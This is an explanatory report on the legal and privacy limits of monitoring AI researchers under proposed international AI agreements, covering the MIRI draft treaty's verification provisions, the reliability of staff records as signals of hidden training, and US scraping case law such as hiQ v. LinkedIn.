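# Legal and privacy limits on collecting personal data about AI researchers and engineers

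## Proposals to monitor AI researchers

Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would have inspectors keep track of the people who build AI systems as well as the machines they use. Few people have the skills to build the most capable systems, and their jobs, papers and travel may be signs of a project that a government or company is hiding. Many countries protect this personal data by law, and much of it is on websites whose owners forbid bulk copying, so these restrictions could limit such monitoring.

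### Training runs and the bodies that would check them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine the model's output for a given input. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The computer feeds the model examples, measures the errors in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce them. It repeats this an enormous number of times, often on many thousands of specialised chips. A run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications.

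The most explicit proposal for monitoring people comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training the existing Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the proposed limit. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still presents this text as the institute's example agreement.

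A ban like this needs a verification body, an organisation that checks whether states and companies keep to an agreement, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. For AI, this body would collect declarations of chips and planned training runs, send inspectors to data centres, compare the declarations with intelligence from member states, and report suspected violations to governments.

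No such body exists for AI as of December 2026, and no treaty limits AI training. A Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which China has not signed, binds its signatories to broad principles, but *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* points out that each signatory interprets these for itself. A later agreement, which 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026, provides for a World AI Cooperation Organization. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, gives its aims as cooperation and governance and mentions no inspections. In September the United States and China agreed to a still looser arrangement, a dialogue and incident channel on "super intelligence", the two presidents' agreed name for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). *US-China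 Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, concluded in late November that finding verification arrangements both countries could accept still requires research, testing and talks with the authorities.

### Why people, and not only chips

Chips and data centres are easier to monitor than people. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August seminar talk, Scher (2025) said that one H100, a common AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 of them consumes as much as a town. Most early work on verification focused on physical traces like these. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including satellite imagery, energy monitoring, customs data and inspections of chip factories. People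 appear in the list as whistleblowers and interviewees who provide information about a project, and none of the methods involves keeping files on them.

The MIRI draft goes further by restricting research as well as computing. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, limits on chips alone would become less effective over time. In a little over four years, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no approval.

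Research, however, leaves few physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The researchers themselves are easier to find. In the 2025 talk, the worry was that each government might hold back some chips before the inspectors arrived, then move a few of its top scientists into a secret project. Their absence from their usual jobs would be an indicator, though possibly a weak one, meaning an observable fact that makes undeclared training more or less likely without proving it.

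As its proponents acknowledge, this reasoning holds only as long as humans do most of the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. A verification body would then have to look for software that anyone can copy, and a list of scientists would be much less useful. Scher adds that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensively monitoring people.

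### Article IX of the MIRI draft

Article IX sets out how states would verify the research restrictions. Domestically, each state would assign an agency to know which researchers work near restricted topics, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Internationally, the article lists three possible mechanisms: interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations. The first two cover anyone who has worked on a restricted topic or now works in an "adjacent" area, even if they are not under suspicion.

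Two versions of the article are in circulation, with different implications for privacy. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provides for monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November 2025 paper covers only "employment status". The web draft is older. In August 2025 Scher presented a draft treaty built around a single international agency, as in the web draft, and said that it was work in progress and that a paper would follow. The paper revises that text, replacing the agency with a smaller technical body that coordinates member states' work.

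The later text therefore proposes less monitoring, but how much less is uncertain. The commentary on Article IX gives no reason for dropping "whereabouts", and the list of mechanisms is open-ended ("could include but are not limited to"). The same commentary suggests that it may be feasible to track the activities of a significant fraction of the world's top AI researchers. Under Article X, each state would use its own intelligence capabilities for verification, including signals interception, within generally recognised principles of international law. A government could still argue that the agreement allowed it to find out where a researcher was.

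In the web draft, staff of the international agency interview researchers. The revised paper instead has the United States and China conduct the interviews, with the technical body coordinating them. The researcher's home state may sit in to prevent misconduct. For an engineer in Shanghai or San Francisco, an interview with a rival government may well be more intrusive than one with agency staff.

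Both versions contain a privacy clause. Reports to the agreement's Executive Council must keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible" to protect the people and states concerned. The clause governs the content of the reports, but it doesn't limit what the body may collect or how long it may keep the data, and it gives researchers no right to see or correct their own entries. For the details, Scher and colleagues point to the practices of intelligence agencies, including the rule that nobody may pass on shared information without the consent of the agency that supplied it. They note that this rule can keep information even from oversight bodies. The rule protects secrets well, but it could hinder a person who wants an independent authority to check their file.

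The paper cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent for monitoring employment. The comparison is loose because the Center, as the paper describes it, offered scientists jobs and contact with foreign colleagues, which makes it a better precedent for paying researchers than for monitoring them.

Scher and colleagues partly concede the objection that these measures could help authoritarian governments, and they name "tracking researchers" among the elements that a government could abuse. But they argue that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, and that multilateral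 control, narrow legal authority and transparency could reduce the danger of abuse.

The comparison will persuade only readers who share the forecast behind it. It also compares the whole agreement with no agreement, so it doesn't show whether the agreement needs this particular element, or whether a version that collected less about individuals would protect almost as well. So far the safeguards are only named, and Article IX itself contains little beyond the privacy clause.

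### Where it sits among other mechanisms

Scher's 2026 paper, which uses the MIRI draft as its framework, lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with restrictions on AI research. Eight target covert projects, twelve organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, including loss of privacy.

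The list has no separate entry for monitoring employment status. The closest entries are in the first group, ranked just below whistleblowers, who come first. They cover gathering intelligence on known high-risk organisations and individuals, and identifying unknown ones. The methods include intercepting communications, examining financial records that might reveal hiring or chip rentals, and talking to researchers and those close to them. Scher suggests monitoring published research to find rule-breakers who do not hide. Interviews, search warrants, lie detection and sting operations rank lower. The second group also includes intrusive measures, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secured workplaces that ban personal phones, but these apply to people at organisations that have accepted inspection.

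The paper closes by warning that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use these mechanisms for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or excessive surveillance. Scher considers whistleblower channels minimally invasive and says that some other mechanisms would need extremely careful implementation, but does not specify which. For declared organisations, the paper favours automated checks of code and computing workloads that involve a human only when something looks wrong. These checks, like several other designs, need far less information about named people.

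### How many people

The case for monitoring AI researchers depends on there being few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate the sizes of several groups, some much more roughly than others.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | probably hundreds | common belief; one laboratory head put those he would trust with a huge computing budget at under 150 |
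| Technical staff at top AI companies | about 5,000 | published contributor lists, plus an allowance for companies that publish none |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | about 70,000 | an estimate without a stated derivation |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | about 1 million | company headcounts, most of them not core technical staff |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | millions to tens of millions | users of AI platforms and online courses |

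The figure of 5,000 starts from the contributor lists of six models, including 470 names for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. The lists add up to 2,708, which the paper rounds up generously because Anthropic, xAI and others do not publish enough detail to count. Three months earlier, Scher had put the same group at 1,000 or 2,000. The 2026 paper's preferred overall estimate of the researchers who matter is tens of thousands. The order of magnitude is therefore uncertain, and the choice of group matters, since a body that watched everyone at the conferences would hold files on fourteen times as many people as one that watched company staff.

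If the contributor lists in the companies' own papers yield 2,708 names, anyone with an internet connection can use them to compile perhaps half of a 5,000-person list, allowing for some duplicates and non-technical contributors.

### The data, and a running example

The proposals involve three kinds of information about researchers: profiles, publications and movements. Profiles come from professional networking sites, company pages and conference biographies, and show a person's employer, role and start date. Publications include papers, patents and shared code, and show what a person works on and with whom. Movements include the city where someone lives, the conferences they attend and the trips they take. Some of this information is public because the person posted it. Companies and governments hold other parts, such as airline bookings or phone locations.

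All of it is personal data under European law, which defines the term as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition includes public information, so a job title that an engineer has posted publicly is still personal data when someone else copies it into a database.

A verification body might collect personal data about AI researchers through scraping or open-source investigation. Scraping is the automated copying of information from web pages in bulk. An open-source investigation is an inquiry that relies on publicly available information, and the term is unrelated to open-source software. Such an investigation can involve scraping, but an analyst can also conduct one by reading papers by hand. Scraping also has other uses, such as when a company collects profiles to sell to recruiters.

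Suppose that a verification body keeps a staff register to detect undeclared AI training. The register lists 5,000 named technical staff at leading AI companies, with each person's employer, role, papers, city and travel. One entry might record that an engineer who specialises in running training across thousands of chips left a company in March, has published nothing since, and has flown four times to a city with no known AI laboratory. The engineer may have joined a secret project or may be looking after a sick parent.

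The register is hypothetical, and no version of Article IX mentions one. But monitoring the employment status of thousands of researchers requires a list of who they are and where they work, so in practice the article would require something like the register's first few columns. The papers column draws on the public research that Scher suggests monitoring. The city and travel columns correspond to "whereabouts", a word the later draft omits.

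## What staff records can show about AI training

Privacy law in many countries requires an intrusion to be proportionate, meaning that it must serve its aim, go no further than necessary and not do more harm than good. A staff register that could not reveal undeclared training would fail this test, however carefully the verification body guarded the data. Analysts therefore need to establish how much the records can reveal before lawyers can judge whether collecting them is proportionate. The evidence is thin because no verification body for AI has ever used staff records to detect undeclared training, so their error rates are unknown. The best substitutes are a wartime precedent, a study of paper authors at one Chinese company and some arithmetic.

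### Hiring, departures and silence

A large training run takes some uncommon skills, such as keeping thousands of chips working in step for weeks. An organisation that has declared no AI project but recruits several people with these skills may be preparing one. However, running existing models for customers takes many of the same skills, and the MIRI draft would still permit it. Banks and weather services also hire people to run large computers, and a job title such as "infrastructure engineer" could come from any of these employers.

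Departures are just as ambiguous. If several specialists leave a company in the same month and no new employer appears in their records, they may have joined a secret project together, but groups of researchers also often move for money or to start a company that keeps its plans quiet for its first year. In June, Axios (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had lost two prominent researchers during a week of departures across the major laboratories, and attributed the moves to competition for talent. One of them, Noam Shazeer, was leaving for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of the team from the start-up Character.ai, so a group had changed employers at once for commercial reasons.

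An agreement would make staff records even more confusing. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If so, most people on the register would soon change jobs or duties. The records would be hardest to interpret in the first months of the agreement, when a government would have its best opportunity to hold back some chips and scientists.

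When researchers stop publishing, their silence can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, searched foreign journals for papers on nuclear fission. He found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years, and concluded that both sides must be working on a bomb, according to the Linda Hall Library. He first wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, enclosing calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb, and appealed to Stalin when he got no reply, according to the Nuclear Museum. In 1943 the army released him from the front because intelligence had confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia's anniversary notice *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

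Flyorov was right about the Americans, but the circumstances helped him. Fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics, so there were few innocent explanations for publication stopping completely in several countries at once. He was also an expert in the subject, and Soviet intelligence could check his idea against other sources. According to these accounts, he looked for papers on a topic, which required no files on individual physicists. A verification body could do the same by counting publications on, say, training across many data centres, using far less personal data than the staff register holds.

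The method would probably work less well for AI. Companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so it is normal for researchers not to publish their work. The MIRI draft would also forbid publishing prohibited research. Researchers who obeyed the agreement would then stop publishing on those subjects at the same time as any who had joined a secret project, so their publication records would look the same.

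### What contributor lists contain

The technical report or announcement that accompanies a new model often names the people who worked on it. These lists are the most direct public evidence of who can build such systems. Scher and colleagues based their staff estimate on these six:

| Model | Developer | Country | People listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | United States | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | United States | 559 |
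| GPT-5 | OpenAI | United States | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | China | 168 |

Each company decides whom to list in its own way. Google's list is almost seven times as long as Moonshot's, which may reflect how broadly Google gives credit as well as how many people it employs.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, examines DeepSeek's lists more closely. It counts 197 contributors to the DeepSeek-V3 report rather than 199, because two people are listed twice. Of these, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and the two listed twice had mixed roles. Almost a quarter of the contributors therefore don't belong on a register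 of technical staff.

A verification body could compare successive author lists to see who had dropped out. Someone missing from the latest report may have moved to a secret project, changed teams, taken parental leave or left the industry. Clerical differences also produce false disappearances. DeepSeek's R1 paper has slightly different author lists in the document and the online record, with nine people appearing in only one of the two. Software that compared the lists would report nine arrivals or departures when nobody had moved. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people in supporting roles without crediting them as authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers, so a program that reads only author lists would wrongly count those 40 as new recruits.

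### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston studied where DeepSeek's researchers had trained because of the implications for American policy on scientific talent. A verification body might use a similar method to fill in the register. They took all 223 people credited in the company's first five papers, published between January 2024 and February 2025, and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. They found profiles for 211 and institutional affiliations for 201. They then used their own software to reconstruct each person's career from the sequence of affiliations.

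Of the 201 people, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Another 49 had held an American one at some point, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States. Almost 40% of the 49 had started in China, gone abroad and returned. For a verification body, the frequency of these moves matters more than their direction. If short stays abroad and returns to China are an ordinary part of a research career, the body can infer little from a move from California to Beijing.

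The study shows how much two analysts can learn about a company's staff without its cooperation, and how such data can go wrong. The American affiliations it lists as current for the researchers include a children's hospital in Boston, a health-care provider in Florida and the American arm of the drug maker Otsuka. Past ones include Pfizer, a cancer centre in Texas and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Some of these may be genuine, but together they suggest that the catalogue has in places merged people who share a name, an easy mistake when it records Chinese names in Latin letters. The same mistake in a staff register could attach a pharmacologist's career to an AI engineer, whose apparent change of field might then look suspicious.

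In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two more papers, the latest from April 2026. The number of authors grew to 356, even though the analysts tightened their inclusion criteria. They knew the affiliations of only 271, of whom 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share without a known affiliation rose from about 10% to 24%. Most of the ten people in the first study who had a profile but no affiliation had published very little and were probably at the start of their careers. If the same is true of the newer authors, the catalogue is least informative about junior engineers, whom a secret project could recruit without attracting attention.

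Profiles on the networking site LinkedIn could fill some of these gaps for American staff, but few engineers in China use the site, so the register would depend heavily on papers there. A paper shows where a person worked when it appeared. An engineer who joined a secret project and stopped publishing could therefore keep the same affiliation in the catalogue for years, and the columns for role, city and travel might stay empty. Anthropic and xAI, however, do not publish contributor lists, while the three Chinese developers in the table do. Each government could complain, with some reason, that the register exposed its own people more than the other side's.

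### How often a flag would be right

Even accurate records would produce many false alarms, because hidden projects are presumably rare. Suppose a verification body watches 200 organisations, two of which are hiding a training project. A signal, such as several specialists leaving with no new employer on record, appears in 80% of organisations with a hidden project and in 10% of the others. On average, the signal would flag 1.6 of the two organisations with hidden projects (80% of 2) and 19.8 of the others (10% of 198). Only about 7% of the flags (1.6 of 21.4) would be correct.

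The figures are invented, and the innocent causes above suggest that a false-alarm rate of 10% may be optimistic. The signal still carries some information, since it raises the probability of a hidden project from 1% to about 7%. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. Alternatively, the body could wait until several signals pointed to the same organisation. If each had the same error rates and they were independent of one another, the results would improve quickly:

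| Signals required | Hidden projects flagged (of 2) | Other organisations flagged (of 198) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6 | 19.8 | 7% |
| Two | 1.28 | 1.98 | 39% |
| Three | 1.02 | 0.20 | 84% |

A rule that requires three signals would miss about half of the hidden projects. More seriously, signals from staff records are unlikely to be independent. After a round of layoffs, people leave together, stop publishing and are missing from the next contributor list, so three warnings may have a single innocent cause. Evidence of another kind, such as electricity use, chip purchases or a whistleblower's account, would be more useful than another column in the register.

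*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency combines its sources. The agency's software searches the web for news, scientific articles and social media posts about nuclear technology, updates the collection twice a day and ranks each item by likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items by hand, and the agency compares what remains with governments' declarations and its own inspection results. An odd pattern in the literature can be reason enough for the agency to ask questions, even if it doesn't prove a violation.

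The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and each needs the consensus of the Executive Council. A body that inspected every flagged organisation would soon reach that limit. If all 200 organisations were in the same country, one signal would flag more than 20 of them, most of them innocent.

The numbers are worse for individuals because there are more people to screen. If 50 of the 5,000 people on the staff register worked on a hidden project and the error rates stayed the same, the body would correctly flag 40 of them and wrongly flag 495 others. Few of the 495 will notice if the next step is a search for more public information, but if it is an interview with officials of a rival government or a request for phone records, any judgment of proportionality should account for the burden on them.

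### Whether a list of people can be complete

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that verification by monitoring the relevant people is "likely infeasible", mainly because negative claims are hard to prove. A government can show inspectors what a particular team is doing, but it can hardly show that no other team exists. It could hand over detailed records of how it manages its researchers and still covertly steer them with threats or loyalty tests. Interviews also have limited use when the stakes are high, because the government can keep inspectors from reaching the people who know about a violation.

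In an appendix, Harack and colleagues consider whether AI systems could monitor all key personnel continuously. This would still require proof that nobody outside the monitored group could do the work. The data would also be extremely valuable to spies, so governments would probably not accept the scheme. Chips are easier to account for because their supply is limited. Each chip whose use inspectors can verify leaves fewer for a secret project, although secret production could add chips that inspectors don't know about.

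A register of AI researchers is hard to keep complete because universities keep training more of them. DeepSeek's 2026 update lists 356 authors, at least 133 of whom had not appeared on the company's first five papers. A register compiled from those five papers would have been missing more than a third of the authors a little over a year later.

Scher, also one of the Oxford report's many co-authors, is more hopeful in the 2026 paper because so few people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but accept that it might miss a handful of people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware.

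The two positions set different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues ask whether a government could prove to a rival that it has no hidden team, and a list of names cannot prove that. The MIRI proposal requires only a reasonable chance of noticing when many well-known researchers disappear from public view, which is easier when the expert population is small. But a government that knew about the register could keep its best-known scientists in their current jobs and staff a secret project with recent graduates. The register would therefore work best against careless organisations, or against projects that cannot succeed without a few well-known researchers.

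### If AI systems do the research

All of this depends on a hidden project needing a large staff. Automation would probably shrink the teams even before AI systems could do the research alone. If a project needed a dozen specialists instead of 200, their departures from other employers could go unnoticed amid ordinary turnover.

In the example of the 200 organisations, suppose smaller teams cut the chance of seeing the signal at a hidden project from 80% to 20%. The body would then flag, on average, 0.4 hidden projects and the same 19.8 innocent organisations, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. False alarms could also increase if companies that automate their engineering reorganise or lay off staff.

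Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since AI systems there could work through ideas and write the code for experiments. Inspectors might still use staff records to find the technicians who build and maintain such a centre, but technicians are not usually listed as a model's authors, and the register of 5,000 would probably leave them out.

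## Collecting profiles in the United States: platform terms, scraping lawsuits and privacy statutes

A verification body that decided to compile the staff register anyway would probably begin with LinkedIn, where many American engineers list their employer, role, start date and city. In the United States, LinkedIn, rather than the engineers, would be most likely to sue over this. Most of the relevant rulings come from disputes between websites and the companies that copy their pages, so they depend much more on how the collector got the data than on what the data reveal about anyone.

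### From an open page to a fake account

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access one has. It also lets people who suffer damage or loss sue the intruder. Terms of service are a contract, so a website can sue a visitor who agreed to them and then broke them. A scraper whose requests burden a website's servers may also face a claim for trespass to chattels, a remedy for interference with someone's movable property. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

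A collector who meets resistance may go through several steps, each riskier than the last:

| Step | Claims it invites |
|---|---|
| Reading public profiles while logged out | Breach of contract, if the terms bind mere visitors; trespass, if the traffic is heavy |
| Logging in | Breach of contract, since account holders have accepted the terms |
| Continuing after a cease-and-desist letter | Breach of contract, now with proof that the collector knew the terms; a CFAA claim if the pages need a password |
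| Passing a technical block | A DMCA claim, and possibly a CFAA claim |
| Using a fake account | Breach of contract, and a stronger CFAA claim because the data are behind a login |

LinkedIn's terms forbid most profile collection. The user agreement at issue in its best-known lawsuit required users not to create a false identity and not to "scrape or copy profiles and information of others through any means", including by hand. LinkedIn restated both rules when it sued another scraper in October 2025. Sarah Wight, its vice-president for legal affairs, told DIGIT that nobody may scrape personal data for uses LinkedIn members have not agreed to, and that "fake accounts are prohibited".

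### hiQ's staff analyses and the 2017 injunction

The closest precedent for a staff register is the lawsuit between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs, a start-up founded in 2012 that sold employers analyses of their own staff. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022) that hiQ's software copied names, job titles, work histories and skills from profiles that anyone with a web browser could see. Its product Keeper predicted which employees competitors were most likely to recruit, and Skill Mapper summarised the skills of a whole workforce. Clients included eBay, Capital One and GoDaddy. A verification body would use much the same records to notice departures after they had happened.

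LinkedIn was already blocking about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day, by its own count. The trial court's later ruling in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (N.D. Cal. 2022) describes how hiQ had worked around LinkedIn's defences since 2014. It varied the time between requests, imitated human browsing and rented lists of internet addresses to replace the ones LinkedIn had blocked. By the spring of 2017, LinkedIn was blocking 99% or more of hiQ's attempts.

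In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter threatening action under the CFAA, the DMCA and Californian law. LinkedIn was developing a product similar to hiQ's, and a month earlier one of its marketing directors had written of "knocking out the competition". hiQ sued first, asking the court to declare that LinkedIn could not use these laws against it. In August Judge Edward Chen issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case. It required LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and remove every technical barrier that kept hiQ from LinkedIn members' public profiles.

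The order left the case undecided. Chen found that hiQ would probably go out of business without it, while LinkedIn had much less to lose. When the hardship falls so heavily on the party asking for an injunction, the Ninth Circuit requires it to show only that its case raises "serious questions", which is easier than showing that it will probably win. The two appeal rulings that followed applied this lower standard.

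### Public pages and the anti-hacking law

The Ninth Circuit rejected LinkedIn's appeal in September 2019, holding that hiQ had raised a serious question about whether the CFAA applies to pages open to everyone. In June 2021 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Van Buren v. United States*, which the justices had decided earlier that month.

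Van Buren was a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. The Court reasoned that the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, and that a bad motive for using an open part does not count. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Johnston (2022), in *The Ninth Circuit Rejects (Again) LinkedIn's Attempt to Prevent Web-Scraping*, explains that the justices worried about criminalising trivial breaches of website terms, such as embellishing a dating profile.

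In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result as before. It distinguished computers that are open to the public from computers that require permission to access. A public LinkedIn profile requires no permission to view, so a letter banning one company does not make that company's visits "without authorization". Facebook had won an earlier case against Power Ventures, which the court held liable under the CFAA because it kept collecting data from password-protected profiles after Facebook told it to stop. The CFAA risk of ignoring a cease-and-desist letter therefore depends on whether the pages are behind a login.

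The court also considered privacy, but only as one of LinkedIn's interests. More than 50 million members had used a setting that stops LinkedIn from notifying their contacts when they edit their profiles. LinkedIn argued that many of them did not want their employers to learn that they might be leaving. Chen had accepted that making a profile public does not mean agreeing to every use of it. But the appeals court doubted that people expect privacy in what they post publicly, and noted that LinkedIn's Recruiter product alerts paying customers when a candidate's profile changes.

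An engineer on the staff register would have a better argument than LinkedIn did. The court weighed LinkedIn's goodwill against a start-up's survival, and none of the people in the profiles was a party to the case. The worst outcome it discussed for an employee was losing access to sensitive information or losing a job. It did not have to consider the risk that a rival government might want to interview an employee.

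The 2022 opinion is strong authority on public pages, but it binds federal courts only in the western states, and it answers a preliminary question. It also leaves open what counts as a gate. ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022), a law firm's review of the case, lists this among the issues the litigation never settled. A password is clearly a gate, but a CAPTCHA, which blocks software and lets every human through, is harder to classify.

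### The contract ruling and the contractors' accounts

hiQ did not benefit from these victories for long. It lost its investors and staff and wound down in 2018, although its servers kept running into 2019 and the lawsuit continued. In August 2022 Chen dissolved the injunction because there was no longer a business to protect. That left LinkedIn's claim that hiQ had broken the user agreement, on which the Northern District of California ruled in November.

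hiQ had accepted the agreement when it bought advertising and subscriptions from LinkedIn, and it did not dispute that a contract existed. Instead it argued that the terms were ambiguous, since they also warned members that others could "see, copy and use" what they shared. Chen disagreed. Warning members that someone may copy their data does not give anyone permission to do so by forbidden means. He held that hiQ's scraping, and its use of the data, had breached the contract.

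hiQ also hired contractors, whom it called "turkers", to log in to LinkedIn and check by hand that it had matched its clients' employees to the right profiles. When LinkedIn restricted their real accounts, hiQ told them to create fake ones. Its training document called a fake account with a fake email address "a good idea". hiQ argued that it wasn't responsible for independent contractors and that LinkedIn had suffered no harm. Chen rejected both arguments. hiQ had controlled how the contractors logged in, which made them its agents, and a breach of contract can support a judgment even when the only damages are nominal.

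LinkedIn won judgment only on the fake accounts. Its employees may have known about the scraping since October 2014, when one guessed in an email that hiQ was watching for updated profiles to predict turnover. LinkedIn staff later attended hiQ's conferences, spoke at them and accepted awards. A jury could therefore have found that LinkedIn had given up its right to object to the scraping, or had led hiQ to rely on its silence. There was no evidence that LinkedIn had known about the fake accounts, so those defences failed for those accounts. Some summaries miss this distinction. ZwillGen, for example, reports that LinkedIn won its motion on the contract claim, but the order denies the motion on scraping.

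The companies settled before trial in December 2022, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its scraping LinkedIn. hiQ also had to delete its source code, data and algorithms. According to Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ*, a law firm note, it also accepted liability for trespass to chattels and misappropriation. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) stresses that the parties agreed to these points. Because the court did not decide them, they set no precedent.

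| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does scraping public profiles after a warning letter violate the CFAA? | Probably not | Preliminary ruling on appeal, 2022 |
| Did LinkedIn's terms forbid hiQ's scraping? | Yes | Decided by the trial court, but hiQ's defences remained open |
| Was hiQ liable for its contractors' fake accounts? | Yes, for breach of contract | Decided by the trial court |
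| Did hiQ's own conduct violate the CFAA? | hiQ agreed that LinkedIn could establish this | Settlement, not a precedent |

The facts behind the last row had changed since the appeals. A guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape*, quotes LinkedIn's allegation that Keeper, hiQ's main product, had depended on fake accounts to reach data behind the login. If so, Keeper resembled Power Ventures' product more than the appeals court had known. In a comment on the post, Goldman adds that a platform needs to win only one of its claims against a scraper. hiQ had to delete everything it had collected, even though it had won its CFAA argument on appeal.

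### Whom the terms bind

*hiQ* does not cover collectors who never accept the terms. In January 2024, Judge Chen ruled in *Meta v. Bright Data*, a case against a company that sells scraped data. He held that the terms of Facebook and Instagram governed people's use of those services and did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out, even though Bright Data had held accounts. Meta dropped the case the following month.

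The decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so it offers little protection to someone collecting data from a website with broader terms. LinkedIn's agreement in the *hiQ* case was written to bind anyone who accessed the site, including visitors without an account. A visitor who has never clicked "agree" may not have made a contract, but hiQ could hardly argue this because it had accepted the terms itself. A collector who has received a cease-and-desist letter will find it harder to claim ignorance of the terms.

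Copyright law may weaken such terms further. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, in May 2024, Judge William Alsup dismissed state-law claims by the owner of the social network X. Users own what they post on X, and the company holds only a licence. Alsup reasoned that a platform that used contracts to decide who may copy public posts would be creating a private copyright system in conflict with the federal one, so federal law displaced the state claims, a rule known as preemption. LinkedIn's members also own their posts, so a collector could make the same argument, but Chen enforced LinkedIn's terms in the same court without considering it.

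In 2026, a federal court in New York applied preemption to a suit by the discussion site Reddit against SerpApi, which sells data scraped from Google's search results, and Perplexity, an AI company that used SerpApi's service. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because they were essentially complaints about copying. Contract claims may be treated differently, since Reddit's surviving claims did not include one.

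### Bypassing technical blocks

Reddit's main argument survived, and it shows why a collector should be careful with technical barriers. Google's SearchGuard system tests whether a search request comes from a human's browser or from software. Reddit alleges that SerpApi disguised its requests to get past SearchGuard and reach excerpts of Reddit posts. SerpApi replied that a barrier cannot "control access" to pages that any human may read. According to Loeb & Loeb, the court disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a door that opens for a home's residents but not for other visitors. The court let most of the DMCA claims proceed, without yet deciding whether Reddit's allegations are true.

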